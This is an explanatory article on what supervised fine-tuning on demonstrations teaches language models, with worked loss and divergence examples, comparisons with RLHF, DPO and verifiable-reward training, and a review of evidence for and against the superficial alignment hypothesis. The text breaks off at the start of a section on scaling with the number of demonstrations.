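# What supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches a language model, and what it leaves to other training methods

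## How a model is trained on demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers. The training adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. People wrote the demonstrations for early assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, but other models now write many demonstrations. Further training usually follows, using judgments or scores on answers instead of answers to copy.

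Researchers disagree about what a model learns from copying demonstrations. Some think copying mostly brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining, while others think it adds skills the model lacked. A further claim, compatible with either view, is that demonstrations cannot convey what people prefer, so feedback has to come afterwards. These claims all concern how much information one training signal carries, so they are easier to judge once we know what that signal is.

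### What a base model does with a question

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to better predict the tokens in a vast collection of documents. The result is called the base model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

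For a base model, "What is the capital of France?" is the opening of a document. Many web pages follow such a line with an answer, but quizzes and worksheets follow it with another question. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a page of course notes, lists four plausible continuations. Two give the answer, one turns the question into multiple choice, and one asks for the capitals of England, Belgium and Italy.

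*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes examples of output from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main base model. Given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and told to make a shopping list from it, GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step (bake, uncovered, for 20 to 25 minutes). Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments. The team hand-picked these prompts to some degree, so they don't show how often GPT-3 failed this way. It did sometimes answer. Given three reading questions about a news story, it returned three numbered answers, though the first was wrong. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes part of the problem to GPT-3's training task, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than do what a user asks.

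Users worked around this by writing prompts whose most likely continuation was an answer, for instance by putting a few solved examples before the question. Two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour looking for the best such prefix. Labelers clearly preferred GPT-3 with the chosen prefix to GPT-3 without it, and preferred a version trained on demonstrations to both. Developers now often include worked reasoning in mid-training, a late stretch of pretraining on selected data, so a current base model probably answers questions more readily than GPT-3 did.

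### The loss, and one token worked through

Before training on a demonstration, developers turn it into a single stretch of text: a marker that opens the user's turn, the prompt, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer, and usually an end marker. Model families use different markers within the same structure, as the examples in the RLHF Book's *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling* show. The model also learns to predict the end marker, which teaches it where to stop.

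The quantity that SFT minimises is the negative log-probability of the answer. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the answer's tokens:

loss = − [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

Pretraining uses the same formula on whole documents, whereas SFT masks the prompt, so the model reads the prompt's tokens but they don't count toward the loss. Some researchers dispute this convention. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that leaving the prompt out of the loss may make a model worse at understanding unfamiliar prompts. It proposes adjustable weights for prompt and answer, with the usual loss as the special case of 0 and 1. According to No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), an average loss of 2.3 per token means the model gives the right token a probability of about 0.1, and a loss of 1.8 means about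 0.165.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the demonstrated answer is "The capital of France is Paris". The model is about to predict the first token of the answer, and for simplicity its vocabulary has only four tokens. It assigns a probability of 0.50 to "What" (the start of another question), 0.20 each to "The" and "Paris", and 0.10 to "A" (the start of a multiple-choice list).

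The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the rest. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives the same formula. Training moves each score against its slope. With a step size of 1, the score of "The" rises by 0.80, the score of "What" falls by 0.50, and every other score falls by that token's predicted probability.

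| Next token | Probability before | Target | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | 0.30 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.44 |
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.16 |
| "A" | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.09 |

(Rounding keeps the last column from adding up to exactly 1.) The loss on this token drops from 1.61 to 0.81.

The training step made "Paris" less likely, even though it would have begun a perfectly good answer. "A" would have begun a worse answer, but its probability fell by less because it was lower to begin with. *SRFT* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the update pushes down each undemonstrated token in proportion to its current probability, regardless of quality. The update therefore contains no information about which alternatives were nearly as good as the demonstration and which were terrible. The case for later feedback is based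 on this gap.

Unlike the toy case, real training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so raising the probability of "The" here also shifts predictions for other prompts. Without this spillover, SFT would work like a lookup table and change predictions only for the prompts in the demonstrations. We can't tell from the formula how far the spillover reaches or whether it helps or harms, so that has to be measured.

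### Why the model comes to cover everything demonstrated

Different labelers would answer the same prompt differently, so think of the demonstrations as draws from a distribution D(y | x), the chance that the people writing them produce answer y to prompt x. The average SFT loss splits into two parts:

average of − log p(y | x) = H(D) + KL(D ‖ p)

Adding and subtracting log D(y | x) inside the average splits the loss into the sum of two terms, H(D) and KL(D ‖ p). The entropy, H(D), is the average of −log D. It measures how varied the demonstrations are, and training the model cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(D ‖ p), is the average of log(D/p) over the demonstrations. It is zero when the model's distribution p matches D exactly and positive otherwise. Because the entropy is fixed, lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

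Suppose three labelers in four write "The capital of France is Paris" and the fourth writes just "Paris". A model that copies those proportions has an average loss of 0.56. A model that gives the full sentence 99% of the time and the single word 1% of the time has an average loss of 1.16, because its loss is very high on the examples where the labeler wrote just "Paris". If the model gave that answer no probability, the average loss would be infinite. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the mass-covering property, meaning that the model must give some probability to every answer that has some probability in the data.

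The same arithmetic applies to flaws. If one demonstration in twenty contains a certain mistake, the best model by this measure makes that mistake one time in twenty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make this point about pretraining data in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If half of all people believe a misconception, developers want a model to know about it but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

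This reading describes a perfect fit to an endless supply of demonstrations. A real dataset mostly has one answer per prompt, and a model that fitted it perfectly would memorise those answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after a single pass through the data. They still trained for sixteen passes, because both human ratings and the scores of a model trained to predict them kept improving.

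Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ D), which averages over the model's own outputs. The penalty is now small for leaving out a rare answer and large for producing something D would almost never contain. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The fitted curve puts some probability under every peak with the forward divergence, but concentrates on one peak with the reverse. This is why SFT is called "mode-covering" and methods that use the reverse form are called "mode-seeking".

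The contrast should be milder in practice than this picture suggests, because a large language model, unlike a single bell curve, can have two peaks. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) likewise ties the over-spreading to models of limited capacity. Covering the demonstrations also doesn't mean that the model keeps what it already knew. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT caused more forgetting than mode-seeking training, although the paper starts from the intuition that it should cause less.

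### Learning from comparisons

Preference tuning starts from judgments that one answer is better than another. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, from the family of models that researchers have also used to describe how commuters choose between modes of transport:

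P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-reward answer is chosen 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons, and trained the reward model to assign high probability to the labelers' choices. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Because the formula has a single reward for each answer, it cannot distinguish a choice that divides people by taste from one that everyone finds difficult.

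Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model, which is normally the model that came out of SFT. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times KL(p ‖ ref), and β sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution:

new(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). If three answers have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, their new probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 when β is 1, and 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 when β is 0.5. Substituting the solution into the objective shows that maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ new), which is why this kind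 of training is called mode-seeking.

This multiplication matters for the argument over new skills because an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. An answer the reference model would write once in a million tries needs a reward advantage of about 14β to become as likely as one it would write almost always. Answers with equal reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. All of this describes the ideal solution. Nobody can compute Z(x) over all possible answers, and an actual training run only approaches the solution from samples.

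Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, solves the formula for the reward, which gives β log(new/ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels, and the probability of a human choice depends only on the language model and its reference copy. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, more strongly when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO pushes down an answer that someone rejected, whereas "Paris" in the one-token example above lost probability only because it was absent from the demonstration.

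### Learning from scores and from a teacher

Training doesn't need a model of human preferences when a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics or coding, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the updates used in the two methods. SFT follows the gradient of the log-probability of a demonstrated answer, while reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own answer, multiplied by its score. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the simplest version of reinforcement learning is SFT on the model's own correct answers. Common variants such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compare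 several answers to the same problem, so that training also makes below-average answers less likely.

Researchers often measure such models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, so a 5% chance per try gives a pass@64 of 96%. Models with the same pass@1 can differ at larger k. A model that always solves half the problems and none of the others has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time, but their pass@10 scores are 50% and 99.9%. Reward training can raise pass@1 by making a model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Comparing pass@k at large k before and after training is one way to find out whether the training did more than that.

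On-policy distillation combines elements of both approaches. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. Training the student to copy answers written by the teacher is ordinary SFT. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer, the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token of that answer, and training reduces the reverse divergence between the two models' probabilities. This corrects the student in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* identifies this correction as what copying the teacher's text leaves out.

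### How the order of stages has changed

In 2022, InstructGPT set the pattern of SFT, then training a reward model, then reward training against that model. The datasets were small by later standards. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reward training. OpenAI said the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

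Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from November 2024, kept SFT as the first step but scaled it up and changed the steps that followed. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, one of Tülu 3's developers, the recipe used about a million demonstrations, most of them from other models, then about a million preference pairs for DPO, and finally a small run of RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. The RLVR step was meant to improve skills such as mathematics while maintaining overall performance.

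DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, made it the centrepiece two months later. Its developers first trained a model called R1-Zero from the base model using reward training and no SFT. They sampled reasoning from R1-Zero, filtered the samples heavily, and used more than 100,000 of them as demonstrations to start off a fresh copy of the base model. After a long stretch of reward training, they did another round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, then a last round of reward training. Roughly three quarters of those samples were reasoning problems, with the reasoning drawn from the newly trained model, and the rest were general requests. The developers thus used demonstrations both to start a model off and to pass on what an earlier model had learned through reward training.

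In the recipes of 2026, developers train several specialist models and combine them into one. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, traces the pattern to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Developers give one model general SFT, then train copies of it into experts in separate domains with more SFT followed by a lot of reward training. They then merge the experts into a single student by on-policy distillation, with each expert as the teacher in its own field. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten teachers. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, suggest that the pattern spread because training mathematics, coding and agent work in one run eventually improves some abilities while weakening others, and because separate teams can build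 specialists in parallel.

Developers have also shifted effort from pretraining to post-training. Lambert's talk reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute, while post-training, mainly reward training, rises from 5% to 55%.

These pipelines still start with SFT, but some laboratories now rely on it less for merging specialists. DeepSeek merged six specialists by SFT on their outputs for V3.2, in December 2025, but had switched to on-policy distillation by V4 the following April. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, still merged its three specialists by SFT on their written reasoning, followed by one more round of reward training.

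## The view that fine-tuning brings out what pretraining put there

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, but fewer than a million tokens of demonstrations can turn a base model into a passable assistant. A natural explanation is that the base model could already do most of what assistants do, and fine-tuning only gets it to do so when a user asks.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this explanation its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, the paper's word for the later training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already continue a question as an assistant would, and only has to learn to prefer that continuation. If so, a small set of examples should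 be enough.

### A thousand demonstrations

The team tested this with 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers all in the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length and dropped any in the first person. Thirteen of the prompts they wrote were toxic or malicious, and they answered these with partial or full refusals that explained why.

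They then ran ordinary SFT on LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, without preference tuning or reward training. As with InstructGPT, the model's answers kept improving while its predictions of held-out text got worse, so the team picked the final version by hand, using 50 prompts set aside for this.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other models, and could call a tie. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained by RLHF. These four models had different base models from LIMA, so the results reflect differences in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The fifth model, Alpaca 65B, started from the same LLaMA model as LIMA, so that comparison better isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Alpaca was fine-tuned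 on 52,000 automatically generated demonstrations, but the workers tended to prefer LIMA.

To find out why so few examples were enough, the team fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on various datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grade. Filtering the answers for quality and style, with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, raised it by half a point. Training on Stack Exchange's varied questions also led to higher grades than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, though the two sites differ in other ways too. A general helpfulness grade might not reflect improvement in a specific skill such as algebra, so the lack of improvement from more examples is stronger evidence about chat than about such skills.

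A smaller experiment is more persuasive. None of the 1,000 demonstrations contained a follow-up question, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The team then added 30 multi-turn dialogues and repeated the fine-tuning from the start. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. After six extra examples with structural requirements, such as a product page with set headings, the model could also write a marketing plan with prescribed sections, although none of the demonstrations included a marketing plan. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse on any topic, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

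LIMA was less robust than commercial products. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

### Few demonstrations for reasoning

Mathematics is a harder test of the hypothesis than chat, because people judge chat partly on style, whereas a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. In early 2025, two teams reported that about a thousand demonstrations were enough for mathematics too.

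For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students, the model solved 8 problems before this training and 15 after. It solved 17 when the researchers kept it reasoning for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

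Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, while training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results than training on the selected ones. The team graded only 53.6% of the selected solutions as correct, and kept the wrong ones because they wanted to demonstrate a process of reasoning. Demonstrations that are wrong almost half the time are unlikely to be where the model got its mathematical knowledge, which supports the view that fine-tuning brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

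Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same starting model on 817 examples and raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. (They averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, which may be why their starting score is lower than the one in s1.) Training on 100,000 solutions from a standard dataset instead lowered the score to 6.5%. They propose that each model has an "elicitation threshold", and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on how completely pretraining covered the underlying knowledge and how well the demonstrations show the model how to use it, rather than on how hard the task is.

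A comparison with an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, tested the role of pretraining. The older model has the same size and architecture, but its pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the newer model scored 94.8%. The same demonstrations thus did far less for the model with weaker pretraining.

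*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result to reveal that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because both teams started from a model that Alibaba had already post-trained, and some of the ability may have come from that training. The older Qwen model had also been through different post-training, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the difference between the two models. Both teams also used solutions from stronger models, and Ye and colleagues used such models to sift tens of millions of problems down to 817, so choosing even a few demonstrations took a great deal of computation. This selection may matter less as models improve, since *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that LIMO's advantage over a lower-quality dataset shrinks with more capable models.

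### Few changed parameters

If fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities, it should also need only a small change to the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune cheaply, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At LoRA's smallest setting, rank 1, A is a single column and B is a single row, so the correction has 8,192 trainable numbers. The total for the whole 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is about 3 million.

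Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method finds the main directions in which each weight matrix already acts, fixes a few random ways of recombining them, and trains only how strongly to apply each one. Layers can share these trained strengths, so a single number can adjust the whole model. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, reward training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Twenty-six bytes can store very little of a method for solving such problems. One theory they offer is that the knowledge was already in the model and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer solutions.

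SFT did much worse at this size, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 95% for reward training with 120. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reward training. Morris and colleagues argue that this is because a demonstration includes incidental wording and layout along with the method, and nothing marks which parts matter, so SFT has to absorb all of it. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, but that bit indicates only whether the attempt succeeded. If they are right, much of a large SFT update may be incidental detail, so its size alone isn't evidence that the model learned a new skill.

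The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. In another set of runs, with a different prompt format and training set, the same model started at 88.2%, and training 13 parameters raised its score to 91.8%. Part of the larger jump may therefore have come from answering in the expected form. Harder problems leave more room for improvement, and the score on one set from the American Mathematics Competitions rose from 30.0% to 54.5%. All the experiments were in mathematics, though, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models. The Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

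### No training at all

If fine-tuning mostly selects a style, a good prompt should be able to achieve much of the same effect. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had the tuned model Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or began refusals and warnings. In one answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were the base model's first choices.

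The method favours agreement because at every step the base model receives the start of a good answer and only has to continue it. A small share of tokens can also matter a lot. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess, where a weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and the difficulty could lie in knowing which of the other moves to change and how.

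Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models with a fixed prompt, which they call URIAL. It consists of general instructions and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. The example answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with an engaging opening, numbered points and a short summary. In one exchange, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers comfort, an ethical warning and constructive suggestions. OpenAI's models scored the answers to 1,000 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages.

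| Base model | With a plain template | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

On the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt did slightly better than the developers' own tuning. Tuning may even have hidden some knowledge. With URIAL, the Mistral base model correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the SFT version answered that it hadn't. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, coding and agents. Style explains least in these areas, so URIAL's success doesn't show that tuning is superficial there.

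Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on the LIMA team's answers with the prompts deleted. This can make assistant-like answers more probable in general, but it can't teach a model which answer belongs to which instruction. An automatic judge compared the result with a normally tuned copy, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time after training on answers alone, and 2.4% without any fine-tuning. The link between instructions and answers must therefore have come from pretraining. In a direct test of this link, the base model gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than the answer to a different instruction in 80% of cases, slightly more often than after normal tuning (77%).

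Models fine-tuned on demonstrations of only one kind of task still followed other instructions to some extent, such as requests for a recipe or a biography. Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems, and 23.7% after training only on mathematics problems. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with more chess.

The team then replaced training with three handwritten rules. One gradually raises the probability of ending the answer, another penalises repeated tokens, and the third adjusts the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", that often led the base model into mistaken refusals. The team multiplied the base model's probabilities by those from the rules and rescaled the result, much as the preference-tuning formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons, which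 is far from parity, but the rules contain no information about any topic a user might raise.

The pretraining data for these base models may already have included instructions and answers, as is increasingly common. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the work with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included such data, and got similar results. Training on answers alone gave OLMo-7B a win rate of 43.7%.

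### Measuring all three in bits

A thousand demonstrations, 13 parameters and a three-example prompt are hard to compare, and words such as "knowledge" and "format" are too vague to settle which of them counts as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) converts all three into the length of a computer program.

They define a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a function that scores each output. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn from the distribution. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

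C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to deal with English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. Now suppose that the program can use the weights θ of a language model without counting them towards its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

The information that the model contains about the task is defined as the first length minus the second. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pretrained model.

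No general procedure can compute these minimum lengths, but any working program gives an upper bound. If a 10-kilobyte program reaches 70%, the shortest program that does so is at most 10 kilobytes long. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs, each consisting of a short Python script and whatever data it needs, and did not count software libraries toward a program's length. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain LoRA weights, and some contain demonstrations and fine-tune the model on them before answering any questions.

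They compress the prompts and demonstrations with the language model itself, which connects program length to the SFT loss. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The compressed size of the prompts and demonstrations is therefore the model's total loss on them in bits. Text that the model already predicts well adds very little to the program's length.

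The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo 3. Besides mathematics (GSM8K), the team tested English-to-French translation and IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters.

| Model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B base, mathematics | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B base, mathematics | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
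| Olmo 3 7B base, mathematics | about 625 kilobytes | 67.6% (best reached) |
| Olmo 3 7B base, instructions | about 3 megabytes | 68.5% (best reached) |
| SmolLM3 base, mathematics | about 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% (best reached) |
| SmolLM3 after post-training, mathematics | about 1.25 kilobytes | close to 82.8% (best reached) |

Without adaptation, none of the base models solved more than 30% of the mathematics problems. A 545-byte program, over half of which was the script itself, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, demonstrations among those of middle length, and LoRA weights among the longest. The three kinds of evidence therefore cover different parts of a single curve of score against program length.

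The same curve helps answer some objections. Chen and colleagues (2025) had argued that reasoning isn't superficial, because training only a model's output layer does little for its score on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs that were shorter and more accurate than that method. Some critics observe that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that reaching a high enough score can require a lot of information, which is why their definition includes the target score.

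Reaching a base model's best score took much longer programs, up to several gigabytes. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, which take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so its longest program amounts to a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this drop as post-training bringing out what the model had learned in pretraining. But by their definition, a model contains more information about a task if it needs a shorter program to reach the same score, so post-training also seems to have added information about these tasks. The size of the addition is uncertain because the measured lengths are only upper limits. SmolLM3's best score in mathematics also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, a level that none of the team's programs reached from the base model. Its developers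 used 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data, far more than LIMA used. That data included questions based on GSM8K's training set and examples of IFEval's rules, so direct practice may explain part of the drop. And because post-training can combine demonstrations with other methods, the result doesn't isolate what SFT contributed.

Another limitation is that the measure shows how much information a model needs, but not whether that information is new. The fact that a company moved its office last week takes only a few bytes to state, but no model could have learned it from pretraining that ended before the move.

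### Only style, or hidden abilities

LIMA's hypothesis is narrower, holding that later training teaches format and style. In early 2025, Lambert proposed a broader version in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, describing post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". Lambert compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then gain a lot of speed by working on aerodynamics and other systems. Lambert's team raised the average score of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

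Lambert nevertheless calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. A few thousand demonstrations can substantially change a model and improve its scores on chat benchmarks, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Lambert gives this as the reason Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on LIMA's dataset alone. Lambert's other objection is that a base model trained with rewards on mathematics problems learns to write out a full chain of thought and then does better on a range of reasoning tests. Writing out long reasoning changes which problems the model gets right, even though it may look like a style, so Lambert considers the effect "far from" superficial.

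The main alternative to the elicitation view is that post-training teaches specific skills. Its supporters can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset on which performance improved with up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert replies that most of the improvement came early, and that reward training on a few thousand problems now achieves far more. This comparison somewhat overstates how little data reward training needs, because the model trains on many attempts at each problem. Lambert also accepts that post-training can teach new skills. But it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and Lambert thinks it is usually safer to assume that the model met it in pretraining.

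The narrow claim is easier to refute. If a model prompted to answer in exactly the right form still fails on problems that a fine-tuned copy can solve, fine-tuning must have changed more than the form. The s1 experiment comes close to this case, because its starting model was already a working assistant, and going from 8 correct answers to 15 isn't a matter of tone or layout. Defenders could count long, self-checking reasoning as a format, but "format" would then include much of what people ordinarily call skill.

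Elicitation is harder to refute, since a base model may have an ability that nobody has found the right prompt for. The view would be doubtful if trained models reliably solved problems that their base models could not solve with any prompt, any fixed opening words or any feasible number of attempts. Researchers test for this by comparing pass@k at large k. The version based on program length is even harder to refute, because it claims only that many complex tasks have short programs. One task without a short program would not be a counterexample, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

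A cleaner test would use material that the pretraining data cannot have contained, such as an invented language or events that happened after the data was collected. If a model fine-tuned on demonstrations could then use this material without demonstrations in its prompt, fine-tuning would have taught it something that pretraining had not.

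## The view that fine-tuning teaches new skills

The strongest evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from tasks with right and wrong answers. In several experiments, a model's score on such tasks kept rising well after its answers had the right form. If fine-tuning taught only a format, the score would have stopped rising at that point.

### Scores and the number of demonstrations

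In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The largest sets had 7,500 word problems from GSM8K, 10,000 coding exercises, up to 15,000 examples of following instructions, and 2,700 examples for "multihop" questions, which need an intermediate answer. For example, a model asked what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* first has to work out that she was Shirley Temple.

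Accuracy on all four tasks roughly followed a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

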